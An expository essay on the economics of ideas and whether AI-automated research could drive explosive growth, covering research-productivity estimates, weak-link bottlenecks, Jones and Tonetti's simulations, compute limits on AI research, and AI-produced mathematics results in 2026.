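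Research productivity can also recover. Between 1970 and 2014, research effort on new drugs rose ninefold, while the number of drugs that US regulators approved each year showed little trend for most of that time. By 2007, approvals per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 11. Approvals then rose, and by 2014 approvals per unit of effort were down from their 1970 level by a factor of 5.

All these values assume that λ is 1. The data determine only the ratio λ/β, the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. If λ is 0.75 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, β for the whole economy is 2.3 instead of 3.1.

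### What counts as an idea, and as research

The Moore's law result depends on what we count as one idea. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises chip density by a given percentage. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that an idea could instead add a fixed number of transistors. Chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, so by that count each researcher became about 64,000 times more productive. They also object that Bloom and colleagues switch definitions, using percentage growth for chips and crops but years of life saved for medicine.

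Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" That is the right question for the feedback loop, which accelerates only if the growth rate rises. Yearly additions can get larger even while the growth rate falls. With β at 0.2, for example, a fixed team of chip researchers adds more transistors every year, but these additions shrink as a percentage of the total.

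The criticism matters more when someone compares β across fields or combines the estimates in one model. If a chip's usefulness rises with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness grows half as fast as density, and β for usefulness is 0.4 instead of 0.2. That change doubled the threshold for automating hardware research in Davidson and colleagues' model.

Deciding whose research to count is also hard. For chips, Bloom and colleagues combined the spending of more than 35 companies and used patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. The blog Nintil notes that the decline in research productivity is much steeper when Intel dominates the figures, which raises the possibility that one company became worse at research while ideas stayed as easy to find. The problem is worse for other technologies. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the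 falling price of light because too many kinds of research contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs.

TFP is also an imperfect measure, because economists calculate it as the growth left over after accounting for inputs such as labor and capital. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites two estimates of China's TFP growth after 1978, one of 3.6 percent a year and the other close to zero. American estimates are less controversial, but they still depend on how much growth economists attribute to education and to better use of existing resources.

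In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) avoid TFP by testing separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents still produce growth. They matched US patents to census records of all private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research rose. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by 2.6 percent at the start of the period and by 4.8 percent towards the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the growth that patents could not explain declined.

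Patents cover only some ideas, and the standards for granting them change. Fort and colleagues partly address this by also counting citations and breakthrough patents, which show similar increases. Despite their results, β = 3.1 is still useful because it describes the whole path from research effort to productivity growth. But if the obstacle lies outside the laboratory, for example in regulation or in how ideas spread between firms, part of the measured β does not reflect the difficulty of finding ideas, and a machine that was better at finding them would not remove that part.

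### Limits on people and limits on ideas

Suppose, though, that ideas really have become harder to find. Economists have proposed two main explanations, with opposite implications for AI.

One is the burden of knowledge, a term from a 2009 paper by Benjamin Jones. Before people can add to a field, they have to learn what others have found, and the amount to learn keeps growing. They can study for longer, or specialise and work in larger teams. As Fort and colleagues note, Jones found that as knowledge grows, researchers make their first invention at a later age and work in larger teams.

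Longer training alone explains little of the decline. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a career, but the rate in the table above implies that US research productivity has fallen by about 97 percent since 1930. Most of the burden would have to come from specialisation, which may lead people to miss more connections between fields or spend more time coordinating with colleagues.

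This burden may not apply to a machine, because developers can train a model once on the literature of every field, and each copy then starts with all of it.

The other explanation is fishing out. In a 1997 model by Samuel Kortum, research is a search among possible techniques, and a discovery is useful only if it beats the best technique so far. If each attempt is a random draw, the tenth has a 1 in 10 chance of being the best yet, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. On average, the first 10 attempts produce 2.9 improvements, and each tenfold increase in attempts after that adds about 2.3 more. Research effort must therefore grow exponentially to produce improvements at a steady rate.

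These odds are the same for any searcher. A machine that makes a thousand attempts a day reaches its thousandth sooner, but that attempt still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A machine could do better by choosing promising attempts instead of random ones. If it chose twice as well as people do, θ would double, but β would stay the same.

A third possibility also favours machines. Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu in which research productivity falls because the growing research sector draws in people with less talent for research. Copies of an AI system would all be equally able, so adding more would not lower their average ability.

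The estimates of β combine all these causes. The share due to each matters because, if machines did all research while people still made all goods, growth would explode only if β were below 1. For β to fall that far from 3.1, limits that machines escape would have to account for more than two-thirds of it. The burden of knowledge seems unlikely to account for that much, but no measurement rules it out.

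### Combining old ideas

The fishing-out metaphor assumes that a field has a fixed stock of ideas, like fish in a lake. In a 1998 paper, Martin Weitzman proposed a more hopeful picture, in which new ideas come from combining old ones and each new idea can enter further combinations. In one of his examples, Edison combined his electric light with the existing system for distributing gas to arrive at the idea of a domestic lighting network.

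The number of pairs of n ideas is n(n−1)/2. Ten ideas make 45 pairs. If every pair yielded a new idea, there would be 55 ideas and 1,485 pairs, of which 1,440 would be untried. If each of those also yielded a new idea, there would be 1,495 ideas and more than a million pairs. The number of combinations of three or more ideas grows even faster.

The supply of combinations therefore cannot limit growth. Most combinations are worthless, and someone has to find the useful ones. Ten thousand ideas form about 50 million pairs. If 1,000 researchers each tested ten pairs a year, testing every pair would take 5,000 years, and doubling the number of ideas would about quadruple that time. Weitzman concluded that the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth. That capacity depends on researchers and equipment, so growth again depends on the number of researchers.

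AI could help by predicting which combinations are worth testing. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl have modelled this use, and in their later models research is a search with several stages, in which AI ranks candidates such as molecules or materials before expensive tests. Suppose a list of 10,000 molecules contains ten that work. Random testing finds one per 1,000 tests on average. If AI ranks all ten in the top 100, chemists who test only those 100 find one per ten tests on average, a hundredfold gain. But the list still contains only ten useful molecules, so for research to keep getting easier, predictions would have to improve continually or open up new lists of candidates.

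AI could also change which combinations people try. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* by Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations fail more often but produce larger advances when they succeed. AI makes every combination easier, especially distant ones, so one might expect firms to combine ideas that are further apart.

At low levels of automation in the model, AI can help firms take on riskier research. But it also helps their competitors, so the next innovation arrives sooner and a successful firm has less time to profit from its own. Beyond a certain level of automation, this can push firms toward safer, incremental work. Knowledge may still grow faster, because small advances come more often, but in some simulations its growth eventually slows.

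This possibility is theoretical, and Bazzichi and colleagues cite mixed evidence on the direction of research. One study of scientific papers found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. Another found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown.

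### The returns to software research

Software research matters most for a fast feedback loop, and some fields have good records of it. Erdil and colleagues studied how Stockfish, an open-source chess program, improved between 2013 and 2024. They measured its progress by how much less computing it needed to play at a given strength. Most of the gains were gradual, but efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added neural networks.

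The output of this research is unusually easy to measure, but the input is not. The input could include only the people who work on leading chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. Suppose a program's efficiency doubles every year. If the number of chess programmers also doubles every year, λ/β is 1. If we count all game programmers instead, and their number grows by 25 percent a year, λ/β is 3.1. Narrow counts often grow faster in a new field because they start from almost nothing.

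It is hard to tell from the data which of the two counts is better. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than an equation in which effort has no effect. Effort may still matter, but effort and efficiency both tend to rise smoothly over time, so the data contain little information about how efficiency would respond to a change in effort.

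Estimates for AI have similar weaknesses. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate relies on shakier data than most people realise. Existing estimates for image recognition, game-playing systems and language models give a substantial probability that λ/β is above 1, but their ranges include values below 1. Counts of published papers miss ideas borrowed from other fields, and counts of a company's staff miss the outside research it uses. Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would now be more informative than further analysis of past trends.

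The numbers people use therefore depend heavily on judgement. Davidson and colleagues set β for software at 1 in the calculations described earlier. In a separate estimate for AI software, Davidson arrived at a λ/β of about 3, equivalent to a β of one-third. He then lowered this ratio because researchers had been getting access to ever more hardware. Each increase in scale let them try algorithms that nobody could have tested before, and they may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale. If hardware stopped growing, they would no longer have new easy discoveries from this source.

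### Whether AI progress can already sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, combined such estimates to ask whether AI progress could now accelerate without any increase in human staff or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model of given ability. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates if

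(λ/β) × u × v > 1

where v is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, and u is how much research effort rises with capability.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the score by about 0.065 points. They set λ/β at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power have each roughly tripled every year. For the loop to be complete, a gain of 0.065 points must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 percent, or about 15 percent for each point on the index.

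They then compared this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the company's first coding agent. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made programmers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so a 1 percent improvement in algorithms currently leads to a further improvement of about 0.6 percent. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

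Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the feedback is getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only the productivity of staff, and research also depends on computing power for experiments. In another survey they cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point.

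But the threshold is just as uncertain. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because they cover different training stages and model sizes. The table gives the threshold for each estimate, assuming that research inputs still triple every year and that v stays the same.

| Algorithmic progress per year | λ/β | Extra research effort needed per index point |
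|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, 9 percent per point would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion therefore depends on a measurement for which experts' estimates differ several-fold. AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how much computing they use to train their models and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share that goes to agents.

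### Why past estimates may mislead

Even a precise estimate of past returns might not apply to AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI agents and experimental computing into a single quantity of research effort, so that they can use data from human research to predict what AI will do. This assumes that earlier discoveries make further research harder for machines as much as for people. If the burden of knowledge is a large part of β, that assumption overstates how much harder research gets for AI.

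It could also be too optimistic. Some algorithmic improvements work only in large training runs. If computing power stopped growing, AI researchers might keep inventing better algorithms that nobody had enough hardware to use. But developers may have favoured such algorithms because they expected more hardware, and AI researchers could look for algorithms that suit a fixed amount of it. Other improvements have a fixed limit, whether humans or machines look for them. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can be made at most twice as fast.

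An experiment at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an early indication of how returns differ between people and machines. The researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human programmers had already competed. People needed an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars they found almost nothing more.

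The result comes from a single run on one task, but the plateau is hard to attribute to fishing out, because human programmers still got returns from further work. The agents seem to have exhausted the improvements they could find, and a more capable model might find others. When AI does the research, the returns may therefore depend both on how quickly a given model runs out of ideas and on how much further the next model can go, which the usual equation does not separate. Data on human research provide little evidence about either, because human ability has changed far less between generations of researchers than AI ability has between models.

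## Research tasks that AI does not speed up

Developing a drug involves choosing a target in the body, designing a molecule, testing it in a laboratory and then testing it on patients. AI might do the first two steps in an afternoon. But a trial of whether the drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, however many AI researchers there are.

Tasks that AI does not speed up limit research if they are essential to it. Higher output can still buy more AI researchers, but each one added produces fewer extra ideas than the last, which weakens the feedback loop at the step from research effort to ideas.

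### Which slow steps output can buy

Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test, and each project builds on the results of the last. If AI makes design instantaneous, results arrive every eight years instead of every ten, so progress is only 25 percent faster.

The delay matters less when projects do not depend on each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, argues that a fixed lag of a few years would postpone the acceleration but not prevent it. If companies start ten times as many clinical trials this year, and there are enough patients and clinics, they will get ten times as many results when the trials end.

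Laboratory experiments are slow partly because equipment and skilled technicians are scarce. A richer society can build more laboratories, and robots may eventually replace the technicians. The chips that AI researchers run on are also scarce, but a richer society can make more of them. In his February 2026 slides, Jones gives the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML as an example of a weak link. Higher output can pay for more of these machines, though not quickly.

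Jones points out that people still decide which hypothesis to test. If only people can do this well, the supply of good decisions depends on population, which no longer rises with output. A shortage of human judgment could therefore keep the loop from closing at all, rather than slow it for a while as a shortage of laboratories would.

### The gain from infinite productivity at some tasks

Jones and Tonetti worked out how much output rises if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Let V be the output of those tasks and U the output of all the others. With σ below 1, total output Y satisfies

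Y^(−ρ) = a·U^(−ρ) + b·V^(−ρ), where ρ = (1−σ)/σ

The constants a and b reflect how important each group is. In a competitive economy, each group's share of spending equals its term on the right divided by the sum of both terms. If V's share is s, the U term therefore makes up a fraction 1−s of the sum. As V becomes infinite, V^(−ρ) shrinks to zero and only the U term is left:

(new Y)^(−ρ) = (1−s)·(old Y)^(−ρ)

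Solving for the ratio of new to old output gives

gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

In the earlier house-building example, panels accounted for half of all spending and σ was 0.5. The formula gives a gain of 2, which matches the ceiling in that example.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output. If σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country about 2 percent richer, and if σ is 0.3, only 0.9 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of output, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third. At σ = 0.3, the gain is 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or about 19 percent. (The March 2026 draft prints 1.18 instead of 1.19.)

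| Share of spending on the automated tasks | Output multiplied by, at σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 1, the gain is infinite even for software. The journal version of Jones's essay also gives a gain of 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2, so the journal example assumes that weak links limit output even more.

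These gains are small partly because the formula keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, as if a third of the economy's resources became idle. If those resources could move to the remaining tasks and be equally productive there, the output of those tasks would rise by half, and the total gain at σ = 0.3 would be 78 percent instead of 19. Many displaced accountants would be less productive as electricians, so the actual gain would probably be between 19 and 78 percent. The formula also leaves out any new ideas that AI might produce.

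### Weak links inside research

In a 2025 paper, Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, applied similar reasoning to research itself. As Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti describe it, the paper also measures a task's importance by its share of costs. It suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research and development.

A rough calculation shows how strong the limit could be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites official data showing that labour makes up around 70 percent of US research spending. If AI made all of that labour infinitely productive while the supply of equipment and materials stayed the same, the formula with s = 0.7 implies that research effort would rise 3.3-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.7-fold if σ is 0.3. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the stock of ideas would end up 47 percent larger than otherwise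 in the first case and 18 percent larger in the second. Growth would then return to its previous rate, so the gain would be only a level effect.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the same 70 percent but reaches a very different conclusion, because its equation assumes that σ is 1:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

If cognitive labour grows a millionfold and everything else that research needs stays the same, research effort rises about 16,000-fold. Nearly all of the difference between this and a 3.3-fold rise comes from σ, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and the other inputs.

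The 70 percent figure is only a rough guide. It includes technicians who do physical work, and according to the paper, AI could also do some of the work that laboratories now count as non-labour expenses.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

The calculations above freeze the set of automated tasks. To find out what happens when machines keep taking over more of them, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which ideas, automation and output all affect each other. It combines the idea production function with two equations for how ideas raise productivity. In the notation used here, they are

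machine productivity at task i = A^p·f(i)

worker productivity at every task = A^h

The exponents p and h measure how much new ideas improve machines and people, respectively. Since p is much larger than h, machines improve faster than people. The function f(i) is higher for tasks that suit machines. As ideas accumulate, machines become cheaper than people at one task after another, and firms automate those tasks.

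Research uses a fixed share of output, so R rises with Y. Research therefore uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, and any automation happens in both. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, λ at 1 and β at 3. Population grows by 1 percent a year, and people's own productivity at each task grows by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

They then calibrated the model in two ways. One continues the pattern of past automation in US private business. The other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry.

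| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person | 2.0% at the start, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Level of income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some tasks |

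The results have changed a little between drafts. The January 2026 draft put income 19 percent above trend in 2060 instead of 13, and Jones's May 2026 slides put it 15 percent above. In the May slides' computer calibration, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

Nobody knows whether machines will eventually be able to do every task. Jones and Tonetti mention looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class as work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades. They therefore ran each calibration with three assumptions about the distant future:

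| Tasks that only people can do | Capital's share of income | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks, for ever | Falls to zero | Rises for a time, then falls towards 0.5% |
| Fewer and fewer, but never none | Settles at around 36% | Keeps rising, and may explode |
| None after a certain date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

In the private business calibration, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth rises slowly in all of them, because people still do enough essential tasks to hold output back. Decades of moderate acceleration would therefore be weak evidence on whether the last human tasks will ever disappear.

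For the middle row, Jones and Tonetti derived a measure of how strongly the loop feeds itself. It is the percentage by which income per person rises when total output, and so research spending, rises by 1 percent:

Φ = (λ/β) × (h + p × capital's share / labour's share)

If Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at the rate nΦ/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. The reported Φ is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for the computer industry.

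If Φ were 0.95, long-run growth would be 19 percent a year, although the economy would take a very long time to approach that rate. At 0.90, it would be 9 percent. The cautious calibration is so close to the threshold for explosive growth that small errors matter. The draft, which Jones and Tonetti label preliminary, puts capital's long-run share at 36 percent, but its own formula gives 41 percent with the parameters it lists. That would raise Φ to about 1.13, and growth would explode even under the cautious calibration.

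With a Φ of 2.06, income becomes infinite after 23 years in a simplified, single-equation version of the model. In the full model it takes about 40 years, because machines first have to take over most of the weak links.

Stanford's economic policy institute reported in *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* that Jones went on leave from the university in mid-2026 to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic. The drafts and slides discussed here predate the move.

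### Disputes over the calibration

Coey doubts that parameters such as β will hold for AI, because AI may lower β by making it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work. If β fell from 3 to 2 and nothing else changed, Φ for private business would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, well into the explosive range. Coey also suggests that AI could raise λ by helping researchers choose what to work on, but Jones and Tonetti already set λ at 1, so this would make no difference unless λ could exceed 1.

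A second objection is that the model contains only the economic feedback loop. It has a single stock of ideas, so better AI software cannot directly speed up research on AI software. Coey proposes separate stocks for different kinds of ideas.

Coey also points out that in the model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, so AI cannot help people with the tasks they keep. In practice, a nurse with good AI tools might improve by more than 0.5 percent a year. This matters most if people must always do some tasks, because growth then settles at the rate people get better at them. If AI tools raised that rate to 2 percent, long-run growth would also be 2 percent.

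The blog Bayesian Investor expects faster automation than Jones does, with robots capable of general human labour by around 2030. It therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. It argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect.

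The point about the data is fair, and it applies to any calibration based on past automation. The evidence for a 2030 date is weaker. The post's main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, a trend it extends from cognitive to physical work. Jones's example in the May slides is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

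Bayesian Investor also argues that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. That is too strong, since a shortage of energy would limit output in the same way. But energy is an accumulable input. An economy short of energy can build more power stations, so the feedback loop can continue, perhaps slowly, whereas it cannot when the scarce input is people.

### The race between automation and bottlenecks

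Davidson and colleagues assumed a σ of 1 in their thresholds for explosive growth, but they found that automation can overcome bottlenecks at a lower σ if it is fast enough. Comparing two growth rates gives the required speed.

Suppose that machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year and that the number of people is constant. As people concentrate on fewer tasks, the most that the economy could produce with unlimited machine work rises by x/(1−σ) a year. The amount of machine work also grows, at a rate g_M, as machines become better and more numerous. In the long run, the slower of the two sets the pace. Human tasks therefore stop holding growth back if

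x > (1−σ) × g_M

If σ is 0.3 and machine work grows by 10 percent a year, machines have to take over more than 7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, about four times the 1.7 percent that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past. If machine work grows by 30 percent a year, they have to take over more than 21 percent, which would halve the number of human tasks about every three years. At the historical pace of 1.7 percent, automation can keep up with growth in machine work of only 2.4 percent a year.

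In an explosion, the growth rate of machine work keeps rising, so x has to keep rising too, unless machines take over the last task at some date. A constant pace of automation, however fast, can support only a constant growth rate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this reasoning to research on AI itself. Its model keeps the number of human researchers and chips fixed to test whether better software alone could make progress accelerate. Better software raises both AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and its efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each chip.

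Research effort is limited both by the share of tasks AI can do and by the amount of AI work available. In a laboratory with one human researcher and σ = 0.5, if AI can do only half the tasks, research effort can never exceed four times what the human achieves alone, even with unlimited AI work. If AI can do any task but the chips supply only as much work as four researchers, research effort can never exceed five times that level, because the laboratory has the labour of only five researchers in total.

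Progress accelerates only if two returns are both greater than 1. The efficiency return is the number of times that the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return does the same for the limit set by the remaining human tasks. In the notation used here, an advance of 1 percent in A raises efficiency by η percent and reduces the share of human-only tasks by μ percent, and the conditions are

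λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

In this model, the pace of automation is no longer fixed but rises with the pace of progress in A, as an explosion requires.

Tadepalli estimated AI's capability from METR's measurements of its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. This horizon has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling lets AI speed up the same fraction of the remaining research tasks.

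| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

An explosion occurred in 49 percent of simulations that drew each input from its range of uncertainty. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations. No explosions occurred when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its values, but they occurred 85 percent of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. The efficiency return is another form of λ/β for AI software, so it depends on the same disputed measurements of algorithmic progress as the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

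These estimates count against the view that human tasks will be the main obstacle, at least in AI research. Tadepalli's calibration uses a σ of 0.61, and at Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 the capability return would still be about 1.9. But METR's tests consist of software and research tasks that people have been timed doing. Choosing a research programme is harder to time and score, and AI may take over such work more slowly than the trend suggests.

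### Whether AI researchers can make up for limited computing

Tadepalli counts the computing needed to run AI researchers but not the computing they need for experiments. Someone who invents a new way to train a model usually has to train one to find out whether it works. If a million AI researchers share the same chips for their experiments, most of their ideas may have to wait to be tested.

Researchers could reduce the need for experiments by thinking longer about which ones to run, designing them more carefully and trying ideas on small models first. But some ideas may need a full-scale test, however good the researcher's judgment. How far careful thought can replace computing depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental computing.

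Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed how much depends on it. Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers, and the amount of computing is fixed. The condition for an explosion in software progress is then:

| σ between researchers and computing | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × the weight of researchers in research > β |
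| Below 1 | β < 0 |

The last condition is very demanding, because with β below zero even a fixed team of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. With σ below 1, more AI researchers would speed up progress for a time, but a shortage of computing would then limit it.

The estimate of σ comes from the choices of the AI developers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that can easily replace employees with computing will buy much more computing per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix.

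In the baseline version, σ is 2.58. When wages double relative to the price of computing, computing per employee tends to increase about sixfold. Researchers and computing would then be good substitutes, and limited computing would not prevent an explosion.

Their second version replaces raw computing with the number of experiments that can be run at close to the scale of the largest models. Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as much research computing, but its largest model also takes ten times as much computing to train. The baseline version counts this as ten times as much input, while the second counts no increase, because the laboratory can run no more large experiments than before. The second version's estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers would be useless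 without additional experiments.

The two versions give different results because they measure prices differently. In both, laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. One version uses the price of raw computing, which fell sharply relative to wages, so the shift looks like a move towards a cheaper substitute. The other uses the price of a large experiment, which rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly, so the shift looks like spending on something that laboratories could not do without.

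Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The second has an advantage, because if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have affected its estimate, yet doing so changed the estimate completely. The baseline, however, has better data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

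Both estimates also use only 27 observations, and the staff figures include people who do no research. Wages and hiring influence each other, so it is hard to identify the effect of prices.

Better data of the same kind might still not settle how AI researchers would cope with limited computing. They might get steadily better at using small experiments to predict how large models behave. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu's result for σ below 1 depends on this skill staying constant. It also extrapolates from a decade in which computing per employee rose enormously, whereas a sudden abundance of AI researchers would leave each with far less computing for experiments than human researchers have now.

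## Whether AI produces new ideas, and whether copies count as a population

The models in the previous sections count each AI researcher as another scientist in research effort, R. In Kremer's model, each additional person adds the same chance of an invention. AI can play the role of additional people only if AI systems have new ideas of their own and a thousand copies of a system have many more ideas than one copy.

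### A model in which only people have ideas

Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, assume that AI has no new ideas. In their model, AI condenses existing knowledge, and people turn the result into something new. If M is AI's ability to condense, the refined knowledge that reaches researchers is

x = d·A^ν / M

where d and ν (nu) are constants and ν is at most 1. Better AI condenses more, so the same stock of ideas leaves less to read. Discovery then depends on people:

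growth rate of A = f(x)·R

R is the number of human researchers, and f(x) is how productive each of them is. Researchers with too little material have nothing to combine, while those with too much cannot take it in. So f first rises with x and then falls:

f(x) = F·exp(a·ln x − b·(ln x)²)

Here a is the strength of the benefit from more knowledge, b is the strength of the burden, F is a constant, and x is measured relative to a reference level. If a and b are both 1, researchers are most productive when x is 1.65. When x is 10, they are only 4 percent as productive as they are at 1.65.

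On the model's steady growth path, x is constant, so A^ν has to grow as fast as M. If AI improves at rate m, the growth rate of ideas is therefore

g = m/ν

With m at 1 percent and ν at 0.5, ideas grow by 2 percent a year. The number of people is constant, which would make growth fade in a semi-endogenous model. Growth continues here because better AI stops the burden of knowledge from increasing.

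Faster AI progress always raises long-run growth in the model, but it can make each researcher less productive. At intermediate levels of x, AI filters out material that researchers would have found useful, which Mi and colleagues call the "AI trap". Faster growth then requires more researchers. If growth rose from 2 to 3 percent while each researcher became 10 percent less productive, the economy would need two-thirds more researchers.

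The model has no economic feedback loop, because AI improves at a fixed rate regardless of output. If AI stopped improving, x would keep rising and growth would fade. Mi and colleagues also assume the division of labour between AI and people instead of deriving it. In support, they cite scholars such as Felin and Holweg, who argue that AI is a backward-looking prediction tool that cannot produce original knowledge. Work in mathematics has since tested that claim.

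### What AI proved in 2026

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists the main results by date. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that would probably have appeared in mathematics' top journal if people had done it alone. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

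The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with 372 groups of results. Its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on about 9 percent. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost including failures was about $1,000 to $11,000 per result.

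Later in October, OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. A wave that starts spread around a sphere can pile up near the centre, and the conjecture specifies how much milder the focusing is when averaged over time. Mathematicians had previously proved the full conjecture only in two dimensions. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, explains that one earlier approach works scale by scale through a chain of inequalities, each of which may lose information about how waves cancel. The new proof keeps the cancellation in the calculation by building a conserved quantity from the whole wave. Wang also identifies precedents for parts of the method, including an inequality by Denis Serre.

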